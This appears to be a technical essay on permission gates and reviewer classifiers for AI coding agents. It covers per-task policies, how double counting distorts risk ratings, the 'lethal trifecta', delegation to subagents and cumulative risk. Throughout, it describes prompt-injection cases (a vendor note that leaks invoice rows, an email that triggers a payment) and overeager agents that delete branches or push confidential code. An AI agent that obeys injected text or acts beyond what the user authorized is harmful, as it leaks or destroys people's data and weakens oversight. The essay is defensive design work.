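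*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) focuses on the language for such rules. A Progent policy sets conditions on each tool's arguments and specifies what happens when the agent breaks them. Code enforces the policy, which can change as the task proceeds. Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the success rate of three sets of attacks against agents (AgentDojo, ASB and AgentPoison) to 0%, while the agents remained about as useful as before. They also found that models could write effective policies.

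These tests mainly cover attacks, which usually need a tool or target unrelated to the user's task, so a narrow policy can easily block them. Overeager actions are harder to block because they resemble the task. For "clean up old branches", the model writing the policy would have to fill the same gaps in the request as the agent did. If it filled them incorrectly, the mistake would become part of the policy that the code enforces.

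The sentences that Yang and colleagues added to their requests worked much like a short policy for each task, and the large drop in errors suggests that a correct policy would help a lot. But a policy writer isn't given the correct answers, so it should show the user any limit it had to guess.

Many tasks also depend on facts that are unknown at the start. An agent told to pay this month's invoices has to read them to learn the amounts and payees. A policy fixed in advance must either allow any payee or stop the agent halfway. Changing the policy along the way solves this, but the new limits then come partly from text that an attacker may have written. It would be safer to let the agent tighten its policy freely, but loosen it only with support from the user or a trusted record, such as a list of approved suppliers.

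### Predictability, explanation and tuning

| Design | Predictability | Explanation | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | The threshold is fixed, but the scores may vary | A number, with no sign of which fact mattered | One threshold moves every kind of call |
| Two-way table | The same two ratings always give the same verdict | Two ratings and the cell they lead to | The designer can change one cell at a time |
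| Ordered rules | High for rules in code, lower where a model applies them | The rule that decided the call | The designer can edit one rule, but its effect depends on the others |
| Policy for each task | High once the policy exists, but the policy may differ next time | Limits that a person can read beforehand | The designer has to change the instructions to the policy writer |

None of these designs is fully predictable if a model supplies the inputs. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Codex's reviewer gives up determinism for expressivity. It can weigh circumstances that no fixed rule anticipates, but it may judge similar calls differently. A table makes verdicts more consistent because a small change in the reviewer's judgment affects the outcome only if it moves the call into a cell with a different verdict.

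Instructions written in ordinary language are easy to change, but it is hard to do so safely. Vaughan (2026) describes a Codex release of 9 July 2026 whose new reviewer instructions were meant to catch more dangerous operations. The reviewer began to flag ordinary pushes to private repositories as exfiltration and standard package publishing as a supply-chain attack. Four days later, OpenAI restored the previous policy. Changing one cell of a table, or one rule in code, would not have affected so many unrelated actions.

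OpenAI and Anthropic now both limit how much of the reviewer's instructions a customer can replace. OpenAI's *Use workspace requirements for guardian prompt override* describes an early design in which an administrator could replace all of them. OpenAI now lets an enterprise replace only the section about its own organisation. Anthropic keeps the parts on how to interpret an action and how to read consent fixed, but lets customers edit what counts as trusted, what to block and which exceptions to make. This division is sensible because a company knows which of its servers matter but is unlikely to have tested a new definition of consent.

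Tuning is also easier if the model only estimates the danger and code makes the decision. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Vaughan (2026) discusses an experiment in which models reviewed proposed code changes. In one version, ordinary code applied a threshold derived from the losses assigned to accepting a bad change and rejecting a good one. When the two losses were equal, this version accepted 58–68% of the changes, depending on the reviewer, and reduced the average loss. When the loss from accepting a bad change was ten times as large, every version rejected everything. Vaughan considers that correct for a reviewer that can't tell good changes from bad ones well enough. A gate that rejected everything would be useless, but the team would learn that it needs a better reviewer, or an easier way to recover from mistakes, before it spends more time on the threshold.

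Applications built with OpenAI's developer tools don't inherit Codex's reviewer, so developers who build their own harness have to assemble these pieces themselves. For agents that do authorized security testing, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that the harness first compare the target, the action and its arguments with the written scope of the job. It should then deny listed classes of action, such as stealing credentials or destroying data, and pause anything ambiguous or high risk until a person approves it.

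A similar order would suit most gates. The gate first applies hard denials, in code where possible. Next, it allows tools with a low hazard rating, as long as the assumptions behind the rating hold. It then uses a table of danger against authorization to decide the remaining calls, with a separate column for actions the user has ruled out. If the review fails or times out, the call should not run. The harness should tell the agent, as Codex does, that a timeout doesn't prove the call is dangerous, so that the agent doesn't abandon a safe approach for a worse one.

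## Finding facts that are counted twice

Rating danger and authorization separately helps only if each fact affects the right rating. In the two-way table, the deletion of login-test has a tool rating of 4 and a context rating of 1, so the gate allows it. The tool rating already covers the fact that deletions are hard to undo. If the reviewer also raises the context rating to 2 for that reason, the gate asks the user instead.

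Reassuring facts can also be counted twice. Suppose Codex's reviewer would normally rate deleting a production database as critical, which always means a denial, but lowers the rating to high because the user asked for the deletion. The same request then counts as authorization, and the deletion runs. A team could make this mistake if it adds a separate authorization rating but keeps an instruction from a single-score design, such as OpenAI's first one.

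Version control can also be counted twice. The person who rates a file-editing tool may call it low hazard because version control can restore the old text, and the reviewer may then lower the estimated loss for the same reason. Suppose a bad edit would take 40 hours to repair by hand but 4 with version control. Applying that tenfold reduction twice gives an estimate of 0.4 hours, although the repair would still take 4. If the file turns out to be untracked, neither reduction applies and the repair takes 40 hours, a hundred times the estimate.

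Some facts belong in both ratings. For example, whether a colleague owns a branch affects both the chance that deleting it is wrong and the size of the loss, so the gate should count both effects. A fact is counted twice when it changes both ratings for the same reason.

### How much a repeated fact can distort the estimate

Suppose 1% of an agent's calls are wrong, so the odds that a call is wrong are 1 to 99. One call has two warning signs, each of which alone would multiply the odds by 10. If the signs are independent, the odds become 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%. If the second sign mostly repeats the first and multiplies the odds by only 1.5, they become 15 to 99, or about 13%.

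The general rule is:

final odds = starting odds × F₁ × F₂

F₁ is how many times more common the first sign is among wrong calls than among right ones. F₂ is the same ratio for the second sign, measured only among calls that have the first. Double counting means measuring F₂ among all calls instead.

An invented set of 10,000 calls, 100 of them wrong, shows how the two measurements can differ. The tool deletes data in 60 of the wrong calls (60%) and 594 of the 9,900 right ones (6%), so F₁ is 10. The reviewer also marks 60 wrong calls and 594 right ones as hard to undo, so that sign is ten times as common among wrong calls too. But most of the marked calls delete data. Among the calls that delete data, the reviewer marks 54 of the 60 wrong ones (90%) and about 356 of the 594 right ones (60%), so F₂ is only 1.5. Of the 410 calls with both signs, 54 are wrong, which matches the earlier 13%.

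The same arithmetic works in reverse for reassuring facts that divide the odds.

| Situation | After the first fact | If the second is independent | If the second mostly repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two warning signs, starting at 1% | 9% | 50% | 13% |
| Two reassuring facts, starting at 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

In the second row, a gate that treats the facts as independent underestimates the chance of a wrong call by a factor of more than six.

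### Overlapping factors in human reliability analysis

Analysts of human error have the same difficulty with performance shaping factors. In *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?*, Boring (2010) examined SPAR-H analyses of 82 incident reports from US nuclear plants, covering 651 subtasks. The analysts' ratings of available time and stress correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action, where 0 means no association and 1 means the two always rise together. For diagnosis, ratings of experience and training also correlated with ratings of work processes (0.55), and fitness for duty with ergonomics (0.44).

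The plants wrote the reports themselves and didn't have to describe human performance in detail, so Boring presents the figures as an example, not a definitive account. A high correlation also doesn't prove double counting. A shortage of time causes stress, so the two would often occur together even if analysts rated each perfectly.

SPAR-H's definitions seem partly to blame. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, compared the method's guides, read analysts' reports and interviewed consultants who had used it in the petroleum industry. They found that SPAR-H treats time pressure as a form of stress, but one of its guides also includes it under available time. One analyst might therefore penalise a rushed operator twice and another once, so overlapping definitions can also reduce agreement between analysts.

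Laumann and Rasmussen's example about written procedures shows how much analysts could disagree. SPAR-H puts the quality of procedures under one factor and the use of procedures under another. In their example, the multiplier is 50 when no procedure is available and 5 when operators don't use one. If no procedure exists, nobody can use it, so an analyst could apply the 5, the 50 or both. With a nominal probability of 0.01 and SPAR-H's correction applied each time, the estimated error probability would be about 5%, 34% or 72%, respectively.

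Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, estimated how much a multiplier should shrink to allow for a correlation. They used figures from Korean nuclear plants, where stress and complexity had a correlation of 0.588. (Available time and stress had one of 0.651, close to Boring's figure for diagnosis.) They assumed that if complex tasks produce five times as many errors, part of the increase comes from the stress that usually accompanies complexity. In the case they calculated, the method reduces to:

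x × [1 + r(x − 1)] = N

N is the original multiplier, r is the correlation and x is the corrected multiplier. The term in brackets is the expected multiplier for the other factor. x equals N when there is no correlation, and a multiplier of 5 falls to 2.59 when the correlation is 0.588.

SPAR-H would give a task that is both extremely stressful and highly complex a combined multiplier of 25. The corrected multiplier is about 6.7. With a nominal probability of 0.01 and SPAR-H's own correction applied, a multiplier of 25 gives an estimate of about 20%, while 6.7 gives about 6%. Multipliers that lower the estimate also become weaker, so the 0.1 for an obvious diagnosis becomes 0.19.

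These corrected multipliers depend on strong assumptions. Takao and colleagues assume that the multipliers are normally distributed, that their spread is the same for both factors, and that they came from data in which the factors occurred together. Many of SPAR-H's multipliers came from older tables and the developers' judgment, so it is unclear how much of the effect of stress is already included in the multiplier for complexity. A team building a gate can avoid this guesswork by measuring the second factor's effect among calls that already have the first.

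### Modifiers that the severity category already includes

In layer-of-protection analysis, the usual danger is double-counting a fact that lowers the estimated risk. This happens through conditional modifiers, such as the chance that someone is nearby. *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, warns against applying a modifier that the analyst already assumed when choosing the severity category. Suppose an analyst puts a toxic release in a milder category because people are in the area only a tenth of the time. Multiplying the accident's frequency by 0.1 for the same reason would understate the risk.

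AIChE also requires the severity categories to match the way the analyst estimates risk. Companies that define severity by the size of a release, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid, should avoid or limit modifiers for what happens afterwards. Modifiers can also overlap with each other. If the analyst draws a wide boundary around the affected area, someone is more likely to be inside it but less likely to die there. The analyst therefore needs to know which boundary the probability of presence refers to before choosing the probability of death.

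William Bridges and Art Dowell, two of LOPA's originators, want companies to avoid most conditional modifiers. In *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (2026), they and Massello argue that a company can test a relief valve on a schedule but can't test a claim that nobody will be nearby. Companies also tend not to notice when a change in working patterns makes such a claim false. The accident itself may bring people into the area. In one incident at a shift change, the people troubleshooting included operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers from two shifts.

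Bridges and colleagues reviewed about 200 scenarios for one large client and concluded that it had misused the modifiers for vessel rupture and for people's presence roughly 90% of the time. They also concluded that it had misused a related credit, for processes that are vulnerable only part of the time, in essentially every case. They illustrate that mistake with an eight-hour chemical reaction in which a loss of cooling is dangerous only during two of the hours. An analyst might scale the risk down to count only those two hours, but the cooling could fail earlier and go unnoticed until they begin.

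Those percentages cover every kind of misuse, not just double counting, and the reviewers were judging one client against rules that their own firm recommends. AIChE is more permissive. It considers modifiers appropriate when a company wants a best estimate of risk and has the data to support them. The client used modifiers because its risk targets were too strict to meet without them. A team whose gate blocks too many calls may be similarly tempted to add factors that lower the estimated risk until enough calls pass.

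The objection about testing is weaker for facts that the harness can check. Code can look up a repository's visibility before every push, whereas plant operators can't check in advance who will be standing near a leak. But the objection applies fully to a factor such as "the user will probably notice and undo it". Nobody can test that for a particular call, and it becomes less likely as people leave agents to work alone.

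### Four ways to remove the overlap

The most direct remedy is to define the ratings so that each fact belongs to only one, and to tell the other reviewer to ignore it. Laumann and Rasmussen would move time pressure from stress to available time, and would judge the quality and use of procedures together. Stress would then cover only fear of harm, including harm to the operator's self-esteem or professional standing. The old multipliers don't fit the new definitions, so experts have to produce new ones. Narrow definitions can also leave a fact outside both ratings.

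OpenAI used a limited version of this remedy in Codex's early instructions. Many calls reach the reviewer because they need to leave the sandbox, so OpenAI told the reviewer to judge the action itself and not to treat the fact that the sandbox blocked it as suspicious. That was sensible, since Trębacz and colleagues report that around 99% of the calls that need review are approved. An instruction like this is easy to add, but a model may not follow it reliably.

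A more drastic version is to use fewer factors. Boring discusses William Galyean's proposal to replace the usual long lists with three factors: the individual, the organization and the environment. These would overlap less, but an analyst who learns only that the "environment" in a control room is poor can't tell what to fix. Boring concludes that a short list may be enough for calculating a probability, while a longer one is better for finding causes. A gate can do both if the reviewer gives detailed reasons but only two or three ratings affect the verdict.

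In SLIM, experts weight and rate each factor, and the formula is valid only if the factors are independent. Baweja and colleagues explain that if the ratings on two scales are too highly correlated, the assessor has to create a single scale that captures both. A gate team could likewise merge any two factors that nearly always change together in its logs.

A merged scale can't represent cases where the factors differ, which may be the ones that matter. Destructive actions are often irreversible, so a team might merge destructiveness and irreversibility into one scale. A reviewer with only that scale might then rate sending a confidential email as moderate because it destroys nothing, even though the disclosure is permanent.

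**Explicit links.** The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), from the late 1990s, has rules for how its nine conditions affect one another. For example, working conditions depend on five of the others, including available time and the adequacy of training. If at least four of those five affect performance in the same direction, the analyst adjusts the effect of working conditions in that direction.

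This accounts for real connections between conditions, but it doesn't remove repetition. If four bad conditions make a fifth count as bad, the estimate becomes more severe. To prevent double counting, a gate would need links with the opposite effect, such as "if the tool rating already includes irreversibility, do not raise the context rating for it". The number of possible links also grows quickly. A tool rating and seven context factors make 28 pairs, and someone would have to decide how to handle each pair that overlaps. The developers Baweja and colleagues interviewed generally treated their factors as independent because the relationships were too complex to model.

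Security teams rate the severity of software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an association of incident response teams. The base score describes the flaw itself and, according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, assumes a reasonable worst case across the places where people run the software. An organisation can then enter "modified" values for its own systems. anpa1200's *Anatomy of a CVSS v4.0 Vector String* explains that each modified value replaces the matching base value in the calculation. If the vendor assumed that attackers could reach the software over the internet, but a company runs it on an isolated machine, the company's value replaces the vendor's.

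The same idea applies to pushing finished work, which is rated high hazard on the assumption that confidential code could become public. If the harness finds that the repository is private and that everyone with access is allowed to see the code, the gate should replace the assumption with this finding and recalculate the hazard. It can do this only if the team stores the rating in parts, such as destination, reversibility and extent, rather than as a single "high".

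The main drawback is the work of collecting the local facts. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, says that only the organisations using the software can supply them, and that this takes time and resources they might prefer to use elsewhere. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*, Christopher Turner, an adviser at the US standards agency NIST, says that organisations tend to rely on the base values alone. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that version 4.0 assumes the highest severity for threat and environmental values when a team supplies none. A gate should likewise keep the worst-case value when a lookup fails. But it should need less manual work than CVSS does, because the harness can do many of the lookups automatically.

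Replacement also requires each fact to affect the score in only one place. CVSS lets a company rate a system's importance separately, and a test server with no real data gets a lower score. If the company also lowers the impact rating of a flaw on that server because it holds no real data, it could still count that fact twice.

For facts that the harness can look up, replacement seems the best of the four options, since it corrects the original assumption directly. It is less useful for consent, which the tool rating doesn't cover. There, it should be enough to define the ratings clearly, so that the user's words change the authorization rating but not the danger rating.

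### A test for double counting

A team can look for double counting by changing the tool with the task fixed, then changing the task with the tool fixed.

| Change | Held fixed | What should move | Sign of double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes login-test through the general shell instead of a tool that only deletes local branches | The request, the branch and the effect | The tool rating rises | The context rating rises too |
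| The user asks the agent to "tidy up my branches" instead of naming login-test | The command and the branch | The context rating rises | The danger rating rises too |
| The user asks for the deletion of a production database by name instead of vaguely | The command and the database | The authorization rating rises | The danger rating falls |

The first comparison is fair only if both tools have the same effect. If one refuses to delete unmerged work and the other deletes it regardless, the reviewer has good reason to rate the calls differently. A simpler test is to show the reviewer the same call with and without the tool's hazard rating. If the context rating rises when the hazard rating is visible, the reviewer is probably counting the tool's danger again.

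A reviewing model may rate the same call differently from one run to the next, so the team should run each version many times and compare the averages. Codex makes the last comparison in the table easier because it records risk and authorization separately.

The second and third comparisons are useful only when a model assigns the danger rating, because changing the task can't change tool ratings that come from a fixed table. A fixed rating can still contain a hidden credit, which the team can find by comparing the rater's written assumptions with the reviewer's reasons. If both cite the sandbox, for example, one of the credits should be removed.

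A fact can be right to count in both ratings, as the colleague's branch shows, so the team has to check whether each rating moved for its own reason. If the team has enough calls with known outcomes, it can also count how often calls with both signs were wrong and compare that rate with the gate's estimate.

### Whether extra caution does any harm

Upward double counting might provide a useful safety margin, since a needless question takes a moment and a wrong deletion can waste days. The 10,000 invented calls give this view some support. Suppose the gate asks the user whenever the estimated chance of a wrong call is above 20%. With the correct estimate of 13%, all 410 calls that have both warning signs would run, and 54 would be wrong. With the inflated estimate of 50%, the gate would ask about all 410. If each question takes a minute and each wrong deletion wastes eight hours, the 356 needless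 questions would take about six hours, while the 54 wrong calls would waste 432 hours.

The threshold in this example is too high. If a 13% chance of that loss justifies a question, the gate should ask at 13% about every call with a similar loss. With double counting, it asks about a deletion at 13% but allows another call at 19% because only one rating reflects that call's danger. Double counting also adds caution only for dangers that both ratings already reflect, so it doesn't help with the push of confidential code, which neither rating flagged.

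Besides taking time, needless prompts may leave some users with less protection than a gate with fewer prompts would. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who respond to frequent prompts by switching to a mode with no sandbox, or who approve commands without fully understanding them. In OpenAI's traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any code. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards turned off. AIChE similarly warns that overly conservative estimates can misdirect safety spending at plants, especially when several modifiers apply.

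An automatic reviewer's needless denial mainly delays the agent, but repeated denials can stop the work. OpenAI's Codex ends the current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A reviewer that raises the risk rating of every deletion could therefore halt a cleanup that the user had specifically approved. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox's limits instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. This also avoids adding a factor that lowers the risk rating but may repeat one already counted.

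Reassuring facts that are counted twice are more urgent to find than warnings that are counted twice. Users complain about needless prompts, but a dangerous call that runs because of double counting may go unnoticed until someone discovers the damage. A team can start by checking a sample of calls that the gate allowed for reassuring facts that appear in both the tool's record and the reviewer's reasons.

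## Finding dangerous actions that neither rating catches

Comparing a tool's record with the reviewer's reasons can't reveal a danger that is missing from both, such as confidential code in a push that both ratings treat as routine. To find those dangers, a team has to look at what the ratings leave out: earlier steps in the session, calls that skip the reviewer, facts that nobody could establish, instructions from other agents, and totals over many calls.

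### Tools that are dangerous together

Reading a private file, reading a web page and sending an email are all ordinary actions for an agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that an agent that can do all three can easily leak the file. Language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions in the text they read, so whoever controls the web page may be able to get the agent to find private data and send it out. The "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

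Separate tool ratings miss the combination because each rating covers a single tool, and a reviewer who sees only the last call sees an ordinary email. Willison's examples include GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues that anyone could file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

Pushing confidential code needs only two of the three ingredients, because an overeager agent can publish it without having read anything hostile. A rule that applies only when all three are present therefore protects against attackers but not against mistakes the agent makes on its own.

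Model Context Protocol describes this risk as a property of the session, which suggests tracking it for the whole session. The harness sets one mark when a tool returns private data and another when a tool returns text from outside, and it keeps both until the session ends. Before any call that could send data out, the gate checks the marks. If both are set, it blocks the call or asks a person, even if it would have allowed the same call at the start of the session. The open-world hint can help the harness decide when to set the second mark.

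The timing of this change matters. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with a hypothetical copy that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys injected text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the copy wouldn't also reveal. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted content, the harness permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. Withdrawing the tools only when the agent is about to read a secret is too late, because its memory may already hold other private data.

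The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection. It also covers only agents that settle on a plan before reading anything untrusted. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code choose most calls as they go, so the result can guide their design but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

Withdrawing tools stops an agent from answering an email after reading it, even when its task requires a reply. Dongol also considers letting the user approve the reply. The user needs to approve the exact message, because an injected email could use up a general approval for the next email. Even then, an attacker who can time the agent's replies may still learn a little.

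Marking the whole session also restricts a lot of harmless work. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls session-level marking sound but unusable, because one excerpt from a web page taints everything the agent remembers. Marking each remembered item separately is much more practical, but it can miss a danger when the harness attributes an item to the wrong source. For most coding work, a reasonable compromise is to mark the session and apply the stricter rule only to calls that send data out.

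Another method is to list combinations of actions that are forbidden within one session, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) tested such a list on 544 simulated data thefts, all of which succeeded without it. The full list blocked all of them, but 39.9% succeeded when a single pair was missing from the list. In separate tests, Muruaga's whole system reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve some calls, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

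A more precise record tracks the data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then tries to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable, but the contents aren't. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which sources the agent used for each file, so the report inherits the restrictions on the invoice rows.

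The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It caught 48 without the links between files, and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. When the monitor could block calls, runs with a harmful effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Both agents used small models, and the monitor had complete records of their actions, which many real systems lack.

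The history also helps people who have to approve a call. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact arguments, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Adding a one-sentence statement of the combined effect lowered the rate to 24.2%, though the difference between these last two rates could be due to chance. Decisions took a median of 33 to 39 seconds with the history and 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt, so a gate should probably show the history only for calls where earlier steps matter.

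In logs, a dangerous combination looks like a series of ordinary, allowed calls. A team can search for sessions in which the agent made an outward call after reading both private data and text from outside, then check what it sent. Willison would avoid the combination altogether, because even a filter that catches 95% of attacks lets some through. Many coding tasks need all three capabilities, but a team can often split the work so that the session that reads public web pages has no access to private files.

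### Calls that no reviewer sees

In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 ran without review because they stayed inside the sandbox. No one considered what the user had asked for before these actions were allowed.

There is a good case for this design. The sandbox enforces its limits in code, so no argument from the agent or from injected text can change them. Reviewing everything would also require almost fourteen times as many reviews. At the 0.4% false positive rate of Anthropic's classifier, the extra reviews would wrongly block about 37 actions, compared with seven denials of any kind in the snapshot.

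A sandbox limits where an action can have effects, but it doesn't check whether the user wanted the action. An agent can overwrite the only copy of somebody's notes without leaving the project folder. An unreviewed step can also prepare for a later one, as when an agent copies invoice rows into a report it will send afterwards.

Claude Code has a similar gap. The requests it sends to its classifier leave out read-only lookups such as file reads and searches, so the classifier may have no record that the agent opened a confidential file. Anthropic offers two partial remedies. An organisation can run its own code after a tool call to attach a note for the classifier, for example that the file was confidential. Also, edits inside the project skip review at first, but the classifier checks the resulting change when the agent commits or pushes it, before it reaches other people. By default, it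 blocks changes containing code that would send secrets elsewhere when run.

Users create larger gaps with their own rules. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. (Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those two percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule.) The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

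A gate with an excellent reviewer can still miss most dangerous actions if rules like these apply first. Auto mode therefore suspends the broadest rules and sends the commands they covered to the classifier. Claude Code leaves the user's settings file unchanged and restores the rules when the user switches to another mode. Suspending them rarely interrupts the user, because the classifier approves most commands without a prompt. In a mode that asks the user about every unmatched command, removing the same rules would bring back the interruptions that led people to write them.

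The harness can expose these gaps by recording whether the sandbox, the safe-tool list, a user's rule or the reviewer settled each call. If one user rule settles many high-hazard calls, that is a reason to narrow it. The harness should also log calls that skip review, since a later decision may depend on them.

### Missing information

If an agent wants to delete a branch and the gate can't find out who owns it, SPAR-H and the Model Context Protocol suggest opposite ways to handle the missing information. In SPAR-H, an analyst who has too little information about available time or procedures assigns a multiplier of 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged, according to the manual extracts quoted by Laumann and Rasmussen. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client that receives a tool with no annotations assumes the worst.

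To compare the two approaches, suppose that deleting a user's own branch has a 1% chance of being wrong and that a mistake would take one hour to repair. If the branch belongs to a colleague, multiplying that chance by 50 and applying SPAR-H's correction gives a probability of about 34%, and the repairs would take 40 hours. Suppose also that one in five branches with an unknown owner belongs to a colleague.

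| How the gate treats the unknown owner | Chance that the call is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, so the call looks like an ordinary one | 1% | 1 hour | 36 seconds |
| Worst case, as if a colleague owned the branch | 34% | 40 hours | 13.4 hours |
| Average, weighted by how often each case occurs | 7.5% | 36 hours | 2.7 hours |

The neutral estimate is about 270 times too low, and the worst-case estimate is five times too high. With these numbers, a gate that used the neutral estimate would let the agent delete the branch without asking, while a gate that used either of the other values would stop the agent.

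SPAR-H's rule makes more sense in its own field. Its worst level for available time is certain failure, so an analyst who assumed the worst whenever timing was unrecorded would rate all those incidents as certain to fail. A neutral value is also accurate when the unknown cases resemble the average one. A gate shouldn't assume they do, because information is more likely to be missing for unfamiliar or shared targets, and an attacker may have hidden it.

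Assuming the worst can also keep harmless tasks from being completed. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built returns a separate "unknown" verdict when its records are incomplete, and in their tests the gate blocked those calls. With part of the records missing, only 76.7% of harmless tasks were completed, compared with 83% and 88% for the two agents when the records were complete. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a statement of what is missing.

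The easiest response is often to look up the missing fact. Claude Code's classifier blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder when the command specifies the folder with a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation. The agent can then look up the value and retry once with the full path, which lets the classifier judge the real target. When a lookup isn't possible, the gate should assume the worst if the possible loss is large or permanent, and otherwise use an average from its own logs.

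Some missing information doesn't appear as "unknown". Claude Code's classifier rereads the conversation at each check to find limits the user has stated, such as "don't push". When a conversation grows too long, the harness shortens it and may remove the message that stated the limit. The classifier then reads a conversation with no such limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that has to hold. A harness could also copy the user's limits into a separate list that it never shortens.

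A team can find these cases in the logs by counting how often each fact was unknown and checking which default the gate used. Lost limits are harder to find because the team has to compare the allowed calls with the full conversation, including the parts the harness removed.

### Work handed to another agent

Suppose a user asks the main agent to clean up old branches, and it tells a subagent to "delete these fourteen branches from the remote". This instruction names both the action and the targets, so a reviewer who treats it as the user's message will think the deletion is fully authorized, even though the user's request was vague and never mentioned the remote.

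Security engineers call the general problem a "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that agents are particularly prone to this because developers generally don't train models to question whether the sender of an instruction had the right to give it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user authorizes an agent only to summarize invoices from an inbox. Text in one message asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that its task was read-only. The payment service receives valid credentials and cannot detect that the request began in an email.

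Claude Code's classifier checks a subagent's task at hand-over and reviews the subagent's calls under the same rules as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, it also reviews the work and the final report, because a subagent with a harmless task may have read injected text along the way.

If the return check finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report but puts a security warning at the top. The warning is meant to stop the main agent from acting on a bad report, and it works only if the main agent heeds it. It can't undo anything the subagent has already done. Delivering the report is defensible because the main agent may need it to repair the damage. For high-hazard tasks, though, it would be safer to pause until a person has read the report.

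Permissions enforced in code can make delegation less dependent on a model's judgment. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), each agent passes on a grant that can be narrower than its own but never wider. A worker that formats a contract summary may return it to the user but can't send it to an outside address, even if the contract contains instructions to do so. Muruaga's system does the same with limits on quantity, so a subagent's count starts from what its parent has already used instead of from zero. It gave the expected result in all 99 test chains, which had two to eight handovers. The tests show that the code follows its rules, but they don't establish whether the rules cover every danger.

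Narrowing would have limited the finance subagent to reading. It helps less with the branches, where someone still has to decide whether "clean up" included deleting from the remote. To inform that decision, the harness should give the subagent's reviewer both the user's original words and the main agent's instruction, each labeled.

The logs can then link every subagent call to the user message that supports it. Calls supported only by another agent's instruction deserve a closer look. So do calls that a subagent makes after its parent has stopped, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also warns of delegates that keep running unsupervised.

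### Small calls that add up

A gate that judges each call separately can allow fifty calls even if it would refuse a single call with the same total risk. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) estimates the risk of a whole sequence with a "noisy-or", which is the same as the probabilistic sum in IDHEAS-ECA. If 50 calls each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, yet a gate that requires approval at 5% would let them all through. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but an agent's mistakes often share a cause, such as a wrong idea of which branches are old. When they do, a session is less likely to contain a mistake than the formula suggests, but a session that contains one may contain many.

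A high total matters when the loss grows faster than the number of calls. For example, deleting the second of two backups may lose all the data, even though deleting the first did little harm. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of reading every customer's record through many small queries. Reading one record may be part of a support task, but reading them all creates a copy of the whole database that nobody authorized. When the loss grows only in proportion to the number of calls, a high total is not in itself a reason to stop, because if each call was worth its risk, fifty of them may be worth fifty times the risk.

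The simplest protection is a counter. *ClawSentry* (2026) raises a session's risk level after ten calls to one tool within five seconds, or 60 calls of any kind within a minute. Rate limits suit runaway loops, but an agent can stay under them while working through a database over an afternoon, so the harness also needs limits on totals. Muruaga's limits include caps on the number of irreversible effects in a session and on the combined reach of its actions. Some totals, such as the number of customer records read, should carry over between sessions, because people often start a new session in the middle of a job.

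A counter limits how many calls run, whether or not they are related. *AgentTrust* (2026) compares the order of recent calls with seven known dangerous sequences, including one for stealing data and one for destroying it, and can raise an alarm before a sequence is complete. Like a list of forbidden pairs, this method can't recognise a combination that nobody has listed.

A model could in principle notice unlisted sequences, but it would also have to stop the agent at the right moment. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *PASTABench*, using 1,139 simulated sessions in which a danger developed over several steps. For each session, they marked the first sign of danger and the step at which the harm would become irreversible. A model passed if it interrupted between those two points and correctly named the type of risk.

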